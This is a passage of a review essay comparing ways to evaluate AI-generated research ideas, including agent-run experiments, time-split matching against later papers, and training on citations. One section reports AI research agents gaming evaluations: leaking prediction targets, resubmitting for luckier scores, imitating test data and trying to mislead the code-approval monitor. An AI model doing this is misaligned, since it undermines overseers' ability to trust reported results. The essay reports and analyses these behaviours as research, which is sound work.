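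They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering without help, including debugging hardware and running hundreds of experiments. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, interesting and similar to their own early approaches.

The agents failed after that. They tested the hypotheses on small, artificial or hand-picked data, then gave up on them too quickly. In the study of tables, the agent rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such method could work. In the other study, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their LLM budget unspent.

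A panel rating the agents' opening ideas might well have scored them highly. The final grades were low, but they are weak evidence about the quality of those ideas because the agents never tested them properly. The grades do measure what a researcher does when the first idea seems to fail, which a rating of a proposal can't. One of the original authors, David Africa, noticed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

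Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had spent months answering the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own answers. The agents had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't simply report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software and saw much the same problems.

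The difference between these results and those of Chen and colleagues probably comes from the feedback. Chen and colleagues' agents got a score after every attempt and could keep whatever raised it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested got reviews from other AI programs, which found many of the flaws that the human graders later found. But a review doesn't provide a next step to try, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

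### Systems can game experimental results too

Goodhart's law applies to experimental scores as well as ratings. While Si and colleagues were developing their 2026 program, the generated code several times changed the model so that it had access to the words it was supposed to predict. They stopped this by fixing the evaluation settings and making the model predict one word fragment at a time.

Chen and colleagues used a monitoring program to look for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data to imitate the tests, and in eight it tried to mislead the program that approved its code. Some attempts did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem, but these figures leave out any cheating that went undetected.

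An experimental score is much more trustworthy if it comes from several different tests, including some that the system has never seen. Chen and colleagues kept one test for each problem hidden from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten problems. When they let agents optimise for a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

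### Quick experiments favour safe ideas

An idea can quickly get a good experimental score if it is easy to code and makes a small improvement to something that already works. Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, to propose ideas, using the experimental score as the reward. Ideas whose code failed got zero.

The average reward rose on both problems, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas for training a model from scratch were versions of two simple, well-known changes, and by the end 119 were.

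The zero for failed code helps explain this. Suppose that a safe idea always runs and reaches 48% accuracy, while an ambitious one would reach 69% but runs only 60% of the time. The ambitious idea has an expected reward of

$$0.60 \times 0.69 \approx 0.41$$

compared with 0.48 for the safe one. A system trained on the average reward will learn to propose the safe idea, although a laboratory would prefer the 69%. More reliable coding agents would reduce the penalty, and rewarding the best result in a group instead of the average might help too. Si and colleagues briefly tried penalising repetitive ideas but saw no clear benefit.

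The agents in Chen and colleagues' study also stayed close to familiar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on earlier research. Two more agents could use only methods that an LLM judge considered novel. They scored at least as well as the ordinary runs, but in open-ended conversations the novel method did much better on one problem and worse on the other. So agents may miss some good ideas because they usually prefer familiar methods.

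Novelty may also have little to do with short-term success. On MLRC-Bench, ratings of the methods' novelty had a correlation of −0.06 with their performance. Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the novelty ratings inaccurate, because a method can be new and still perform badly. A field that judged ideas only by quick results would have no reason to fund such methods.

Another problem is that the tests were small. Each idea for training from scratch was tested for 25 minutes on a model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Si and colleagues warn that the winning ideas may not work on larger models or other data. Chen and colleagues found that their best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but the largest commercial models are much bigger than that.

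### Where there is no cheap experiment

Most of these tests come from machine learning, where a useful experiment can take half an hour. A clinical trial or a long-term study of schoolchildren takes years, and automation can't make the patients or pupils respond faster. Theoretical fields may have no experiments to run.

Even AI safety has problems where results are hard to check. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public tests, and they caution that their results may not extend to research on such problems. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, so each test would be slow and expensive. Other behaviour may be too rare or too new for anyone to have built a test.

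One suggestion for slow experiments is to train a model to predict which ideas will work, and run only the most promising ones. Wen and colleagues built an early forecaster of this kind, trained on published results. But a forecast is another proxy, and researchers would still have to carry out some of the ideas it rejects to find out whether it was right.

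## Is what scientists later publish a better yardstick?

Where experiments are slow or expensive, researchers can instead compare AI ideas with the papers scientists later publish. This is inexpensive, and the papers show which ideas scientists thought were worth months of work. But the comparison measures how well a system predicts what a field will do, which it can do without having good ideas. In the larger of the two main studies, the models whose ideas matched later papers most often were generally the ones that expert reviewers rated lowest.

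### How a time split works

A time-split evaluation scores ideas generated from literature up to a cutoff date against papers published after it. Investors test trading rules in much the same way, by running them on old prices. It takes four steps:

1. Choose a cutoff date and collect papers from before and after it.
2. Let the AI system read only the earlier papers, and ask it for ideas.
3. Look for later papers that resemble each idea.
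4. Turn the matches into a score, which may also depend on how well the matching papers did.

Comparing an LLM's ideas with later papers doesn't require anyone to rate the ideas, but someone still has to decide how similar a paper must be to an idea to count as a match. The papers also have to be published after the LLM's training data ends. Otherwise, the LLM may have been trained on them and could score well by remembering them.

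### Matching 200 ideas to later papers

In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) set the cutoff at June 2023 and asked Llama 3.3 70B for 200 ideas on ten AI topics, such as image generation and LLM agents. For half the ideas, the model started from an earlier paper, searched for related ones, and proposed a problem and a method. For the other half, it got only the topic's name.

Jiang then compared the ideas with 27,589 AI papers from June 2023 to December 2025, using SPECTER2, a model that converts scientific texts into lists of numbers so that related texts get similar lists. A paper counted as a match if it was among the 20 closest to the idea and had a similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. Each paper $p$ has an impact score

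$$h(p) = 0.6\,\hat{c}(p) + 0.4\,v(p)$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the least-cited paper in the pool gets 0 and the most-cited gets 1. The other term, $v$, is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading AI conferences and 0 if it did not. An idea gets the score of its best match, or zero if nothing matches.

The ideas from the system that searched the literature averaged 0.297 and those from the plain system averaged 0.119, a 2.5-fold gap. An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, rated the same ideas out of ten, and the two sets had almost identical overall averages (7.44 and 7.40). But the plain system's ideas scored higher for novelty (7.11 against 6.68) and lower for feasibility (7.09 against 7.68).

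Most of the 2.5-fold gap comes from how often the ideas had a match. The literature-searching system had a match for 81% of its ideas and the plain one for 42%. Among the ideas with a match, the averages were much closer, at about 0.37 and 0.28.

Citations hardly affected the typical score. The median for the literature-searching system was 0.403, and an idea gets 0.4 for resembling a paper at one of the seven conferences. The other 0.003 implies that the matching paper had about 0.5% as many citations as the most-cited paper in the pool. A few very highly cited papers push the citation scores of the rest towards zero, so the measure mostly reflects whether an idea resembles a conference paper.

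The size of the gap also depends on the similarity threshold. SPECTER2 scores most pairs of AI texts between 0.91 and 0.98, so small changes to the threshold matter. The gap was 1.1-fold at 0.93 and 3.8-fold at 0.965, and Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the two systems well. The literature-searching system was ahead at every threshold, but 2.5-fold is not a stable estimate of its lead. Jiang also acknowledges that SPECTER2 mainly captures similarity of topic, so a matching paper and idea may not propose the same thing.

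### Does novelty predict failure?

Among the literature-searching system's ideas, the LLM judge's novelty ratings correlated at −0.29 with the scores based on later papers. Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound new. *Intern-Atlas* (2026), a later paper, goes further, citing the result as showing that LLM-judged novelty correlates negatively with scientific impact.

The evidence is too narrow for that. It comes from one judge and 100 ideas, and the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly −0.46 to −0.10. For the plain system's ideas, the correlation was −0.14 and not significant. Even a perfect judge of novelty might produce a negative correlation, because an idea that continues a busy line of research is both less novel and more likely to resemble later papers. No person rated the ideas, so the study is not direct evidence about expert ratings.

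### When the model may have read the answers

The LLM's training data should end before the cutoff, but Jiang writes that it should end after it, with a safety margin. Llama 3.3's data ran to December 2023, so the model could have read papers from the first six months of the period it was supposed to predict. Those papers also had the most time to collect citations.

One of the showcase ideas from Jiang's system was an adapter for controlling image generators. It matched IP-Adapter, a paper with 1,397 citations, at a similarity of 0.977. But IP-Adapter came out in August 2023, so the model may have already known about it. Both systems used the same LLM, so such leakage doesn't obviously explain the gap between them, though it makes it hard to tell how much either one was predicting rather than recalling.

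An astronomy pilot, *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), found a pattern that looks like leakage. Questions from an LLM working on its own scored highest for similarity to the literature of 2021 to 2026, at 0.732, compared with 0.593 to 0.668 for the other systems. But later papers partly addressed 90% of the LLM's questions and fully answered none. The LLM had apparently picked up the vocabulary of the later papers without asking questions specific enough for them to answer fully.

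One remedy is to move the cutoff to a date after the model's knowledge ends. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark for judging scientific ideas, uses January 2025 for most models and 1 September 2025 for GPT-5.2, whose knowledge ended the day before. Another remedy is to check whether the model remembers the later papers. For IdeaScientist, Liu and colleagues used a cutoff of January 2026 and asked each of five models about ten later papers. None recognised any of them, but Liu and colleagues caution that a model could still remember a paper's method in different words.

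### Comparing AI proposals with a whole field

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared large sets of AI proposals with the output of whole research communities in four areas of AI: machine learning systems, code generation, automated research and world models, which predict how an environment will change. The AI agents could search papers up to the end of 2025. The comparison set was 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

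Agents based on six LLMs wrote more than 90,000 proposals. Each agent had 20 steps to search, read abstracts, and draft and submit one proposal. Some agents got no direction, some got a topic, some got a summary of what was popular in the area, and some could read other agents' earlier proposals.

To compare ideas, Zhong and colleagues had an LLM divide each abstract into five parts: the type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. For each 2026 paper, they found the five most similar proposals, and another LLM judged whether any of them shared each part. Rare agreements count for more, with a weight for part $i$ of

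$$w_i = -\log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of 2026 papers that have a match on that part among the other 2026 papers. In machine learning systems, 28.3% of papers shared a problem with another paper, so a matching problem has a weight of 1.8. Only 4.0% shared an approach, so a matching approach has a weight of 4.6. A paper's score is the weight of its matched parts divided by the total weight, and the final score is the average over all the papers.

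Zhong and colleagues then scored the 2026 papers against one another in the same way to get a human level, which was 10.5% to 13.9% depending on the area, so it is normal for a researcher's idea to have no close counterpart. The AI proposals averaged about 18% of the human level. They reached about 26% on a separate measure of whether they drew on the same earlier papers.

These results also suggest that Jiang's study counted matches generously. In that study, 81% of one system's ideas matched a later paper, whereas Zhong and colleagues' LLM judge found the same overall idea in fewer than one in 1,000 of the proposal-paper pairs it compared. The models and fields differ, but most of Jiang's matches were probably in topic rather than in the specific idea. Zhong and colleagues' judge is also imperfect. On 40 test pairs, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 87.5% of the time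 about the problem and the approach, and 70% of the time about the motivation.

The AI agents were much better at finding the right area than the right idea. In automated research, one set of proposals covered 94.5% of the tasks that people worked on and 91.1% of their methods, weighted by how common each was, but only 50.4% of the combinations of task and method. The agents also often identified a problem that researchers went on to address but proposed a different solution.

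For example, some LLMs are made up of many "experts", only a few of which are active at a time. On a small device, most experts have to stay in storage that is slow to load from. A 2026 paper, *ReMoE*, proposed retraining the part of the model that picks the experts so that it reuses recent ones. One AI proposal left the model unchanged and tried to predict which experts it would need. Another proposal from the same LLM had the same idea as the paper.

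The human level is a demanding comparison because researchers who published in 2026 could read one another's new work during the year, and many were probably continuing their own projects. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reconstruct what each researcher had read, and they treat the human level as a record of where research went, not as a score achieved under the same conditions. The number of proposals seems to matter less. Each set had 300 proposals to compare with thousands of papers, but when Zhong and colleagues made some sets 3.8 to 17 times larger, the scores rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

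Memory of the 2026 papers doesn't seem to have helped the models either. The two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four newer ones reached 14%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, has training data that ends in March 2026. Relative to the human level, it did about as well on papers from after that date as on earlier ones.

### The best matches had the worst reviews

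Zhong and colleagues also had experts rate some of the proposals, so the ratings can be used to check whether models that match the field better also write better proposals. The table compares each model's idea matching, averaged over the four areas, with the reviewers' overall rating from 0 to 100. The matching figures are for agents that could read one another's work, but the ratings are for proposals from the other three groups of agents.

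| LLM | Idea matching | Reviewers' overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.2% | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.6% | 35.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4% | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.9% | 44.4 |
| K2 Horizon | 1.5% | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.3% | 46.9 |
| 2026 papers | 12.3% | 49.5 |

Among the AI models, idea matching almost exactly reverses the reviewers' order. Reviewers read only 16 proposals from each model, so the differences between the last three mean little, but Llama 4 Scout is clearly at opposite ends of the two rankings. Reviewers liked its proposals least and gave them 13.5 out of 100 for soundness, yet a developer who chose between these models by idea matching would have picked it. This may be because plain, conventional proposals share a problem or a motivation with a paper more easily than detailed ones do.

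### Proposals that no paper matched

An AI proposal without a match could be a weak idea or a good one that nobody has tried. The publication record doesn't show which, so Zhong and colleagues went back to expert ratings, the measure that time-split evaluation is meant to replace. Eleven reviewers, two per document, scored 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without being told the source. Half of each group had a match in the other, though some matched only on the problem.

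| Criterion (0 to 100) | AI, matched | AI, unmatched | Papers, matched | Papers, unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 39.2 | 37.9 | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| Soundness | 40.6 | 36.5 | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Contribution | 45.5 | 45.1 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| Feasibility | 66.2 | 61.5 | 74.5 | 76.3 |
| Expected success | 54.2 | 46.6 | 69.0 | 72.4 |

Unmatched AI proposals scored 26 points lower than unmatched papers on expected success, while matched proposals scored 15 points lower than matched papers. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals are weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

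The overall ratings offer little support for this, since matched and unmatched AI proposals scored almost the same. The conclusion depends mostly on reviewers' forecasts of success, and when Si and colleagues had people carry out ideas, such forecasts predicted the results poorly. The two AI groups also differed in expected success by only 7.6 points. If individual scores typically vary by one step on the five-step scale (25 points), that is about two standard errors, which is barely significant.

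The comparison with human papers has further problems. Reviewers correctly identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated and wrongly said the same of 39% of the papers, so they could often tell which was which. They also read each document's abstract. Abstracts of finished papers usually report results, and *ReMoE*'s lists several speed gains, so unless someone had removed the results, reviewers would expect the papers to succeed.

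An average can also hide a few good proposals. One unmatched proposal from Claude Haiku 4.5, for modelling how an environment changes, got an overall score of 75 from a reviewer who thought a person had written it. Unmatched human papers scored about as well as matched ones, so lacking a match is not generally a sign of weakness.

### Training a model on later citations

Later papers can also be used for training. Zhao, Cao and Ling (2026), in *Where Research Ideation Begins*, trained a small model to read a paper and name three limitations that could motivate follow-up work. The training examples came from later papers that cited the original, identified a specific shortcoming in it and made fixing that shortcoming their main contribution. An LLM found 18,279 such examples, and people who checked 400 of them judged that 87% met all the criteria.

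The model, based on Qwen3-8B, learned to reproduce these limitations, then trained on the best of its own attempts. A final stage of reinforcement learning rewarded it for covering as many of the known limitations as possible without repetition.

Zhao and colleagues tested it on papers from 2024 and 2025. An answer earned 1 point for naming the same specific shortcoming as a later paper, 0.6 for the right component and 0.2 for the right general type. The trained model earned an average of 0.452 of the available points, compared with 0.262 for the best untrained model and 0.204 for Qwen3-8B before training. Alibaba hasn't published when Qwen3's training data ends, so the model may have seen some of the test papers, but the untrained version would have had the same advantage.

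They also trained versions of the model on different kinds of limitations, using the same papers and the same amount of data:

| Source of the training examples | Score on limitations that later papers addressed |
|---|---|
| Limitations the authors stated | 0.193 |
| Criticisms from reviewers | 0.219 |
| Flaws planted artificially | 0.236 |
| Limitations from later citing papers | 0.353 |

Training on later citations unsurprisingly did best, because the test measures exactly what that training teaches. The low score for reviewers' criticisms is more informative, as it suggests that reviewers' complaints are a poor guide to what researchers later fix.

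The pilot study gives a reason to train on this signal instead of waiting for larger models. Larger Qwen3 models were better at picking out the limitation that later work addressed, but no better at coming up with it themselves. When choosing from eight options, the 0.6-billion-parameter model was correct 14.8% of the time and the 32-billion-parameter model 36.8%, where guessing would give 12.5%.

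When a different LLM wrote ideas starting from limitations the trained model had identified, the ideas' alignment with later papers rose from 0.302 to 0.480 on a scale from 0 to 1. Human raters found these ideas more relevant and specific, but not significantly more novel or feasible. Zhao and colleagues describe their data as a proxy for whether researchers can act on a limitation, not a measure of scientific value.

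In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write whole proposals using papers from 2024. An LLM then scored each proposal on how closely it matched the most similar paper from 2025. Training raised the largest model's score from 63.0 to 69.7.

Wang and colleagues gave the models research questions extracted from the later papers, after removing hints about the answers. Before training, the largest model scored 62.6 with only the question and 51.3 with only the earlier papers. Much of the score therefore came from being given a question that researchers went on to ask, and choosing the question is a large part of research taste.

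Experts compared 60 of the trained model's proposals with proposals that an LLM had derived from published papers. They preferred the model's proposal 25 times and the paper-derived one 25 times, and called ten ties. Wang and colleagues reasonably call this "competitive", but it doesn't establish equality, because the 95% interval for the model's win rate, excluding ties, runs from about 36% to 64%.

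### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that these measures reward conformity. An idea so obvious that five groups will publish it within a year scores well, although the field would have had it anyway, while an idea that would never occur to anyone else scores zero. Training on the score would make a system propose more of what researchers are already about to do.

Jiang calls this an acceptable trade-off, because anticipating real research trends is worth measuring even if it is only part of quality. Wang and colleagues describe their score as a surrogate for quality only in a narrow sense. Zhong and colleagues reply that they use "research taste" descriptively, to mean the choices a community makes, and that low matching doesn't by itself imply low quality. But their main conclusion goes further. They say that low matching reflects a deficit in taste, and they rely on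 the expert review to support this.

A related objection is that good ideas may go unpursued for lack of time, money or interest. Jiang accepts that a score of zero doesn't make an idea bad, yet labels ideas "overhyped" if the LLM judge rated them highly and no paper matched. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026), an analysis of research funding, notes that "sleeping beauties", papers that a field ignores for years and then takes up, are rare. This is some evidence that neglected ideas usually stay neglected, but it comes from published papers, which other researchers could read, and not from AI proposals that nobody has seen.

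Time-split scores also take a long time to produce. Jiang's test covered 30 months. A test of that length for a model whose training data ended in January 2026 would finish in July 2028, when the model would be long out of date. Zhong and colleagues shorten the wait by counting any paper released within eight months and ignoring citations. They have also opened a leaderboard that scores proposals written now against papers released later, which removes the risk of leakage.

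A test on future papers is also harder to tune to a known answer. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) sets out a strict protocol for forecasting which fields will grow. The forecaster seals a list of fixed length and defines success in advance. The protocol also requires a base rate, because predicting growth is no achievement if most topics grew. Zhong and colleagues' human level provides a similar baseline for matching. Jiang's study has no such baseline, so we don't know how often ideas from human researchers would have matched.

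Finally, citations are a flawed measure of an idea. Li and Chen argue that citations, awards and conference acceptances reflect a paper's execution, writing, timing and authorship as well as its idea, and that a reward model trained on them inherits their bias. Counting every later paper equally, as Zhong and colleagues do, removes part of the problem. They argue that even a weak paper marks a direction that a researcher chose to pursue. But under this approach, a system gets as much credit for anticipating a forgettable paper as an important one.
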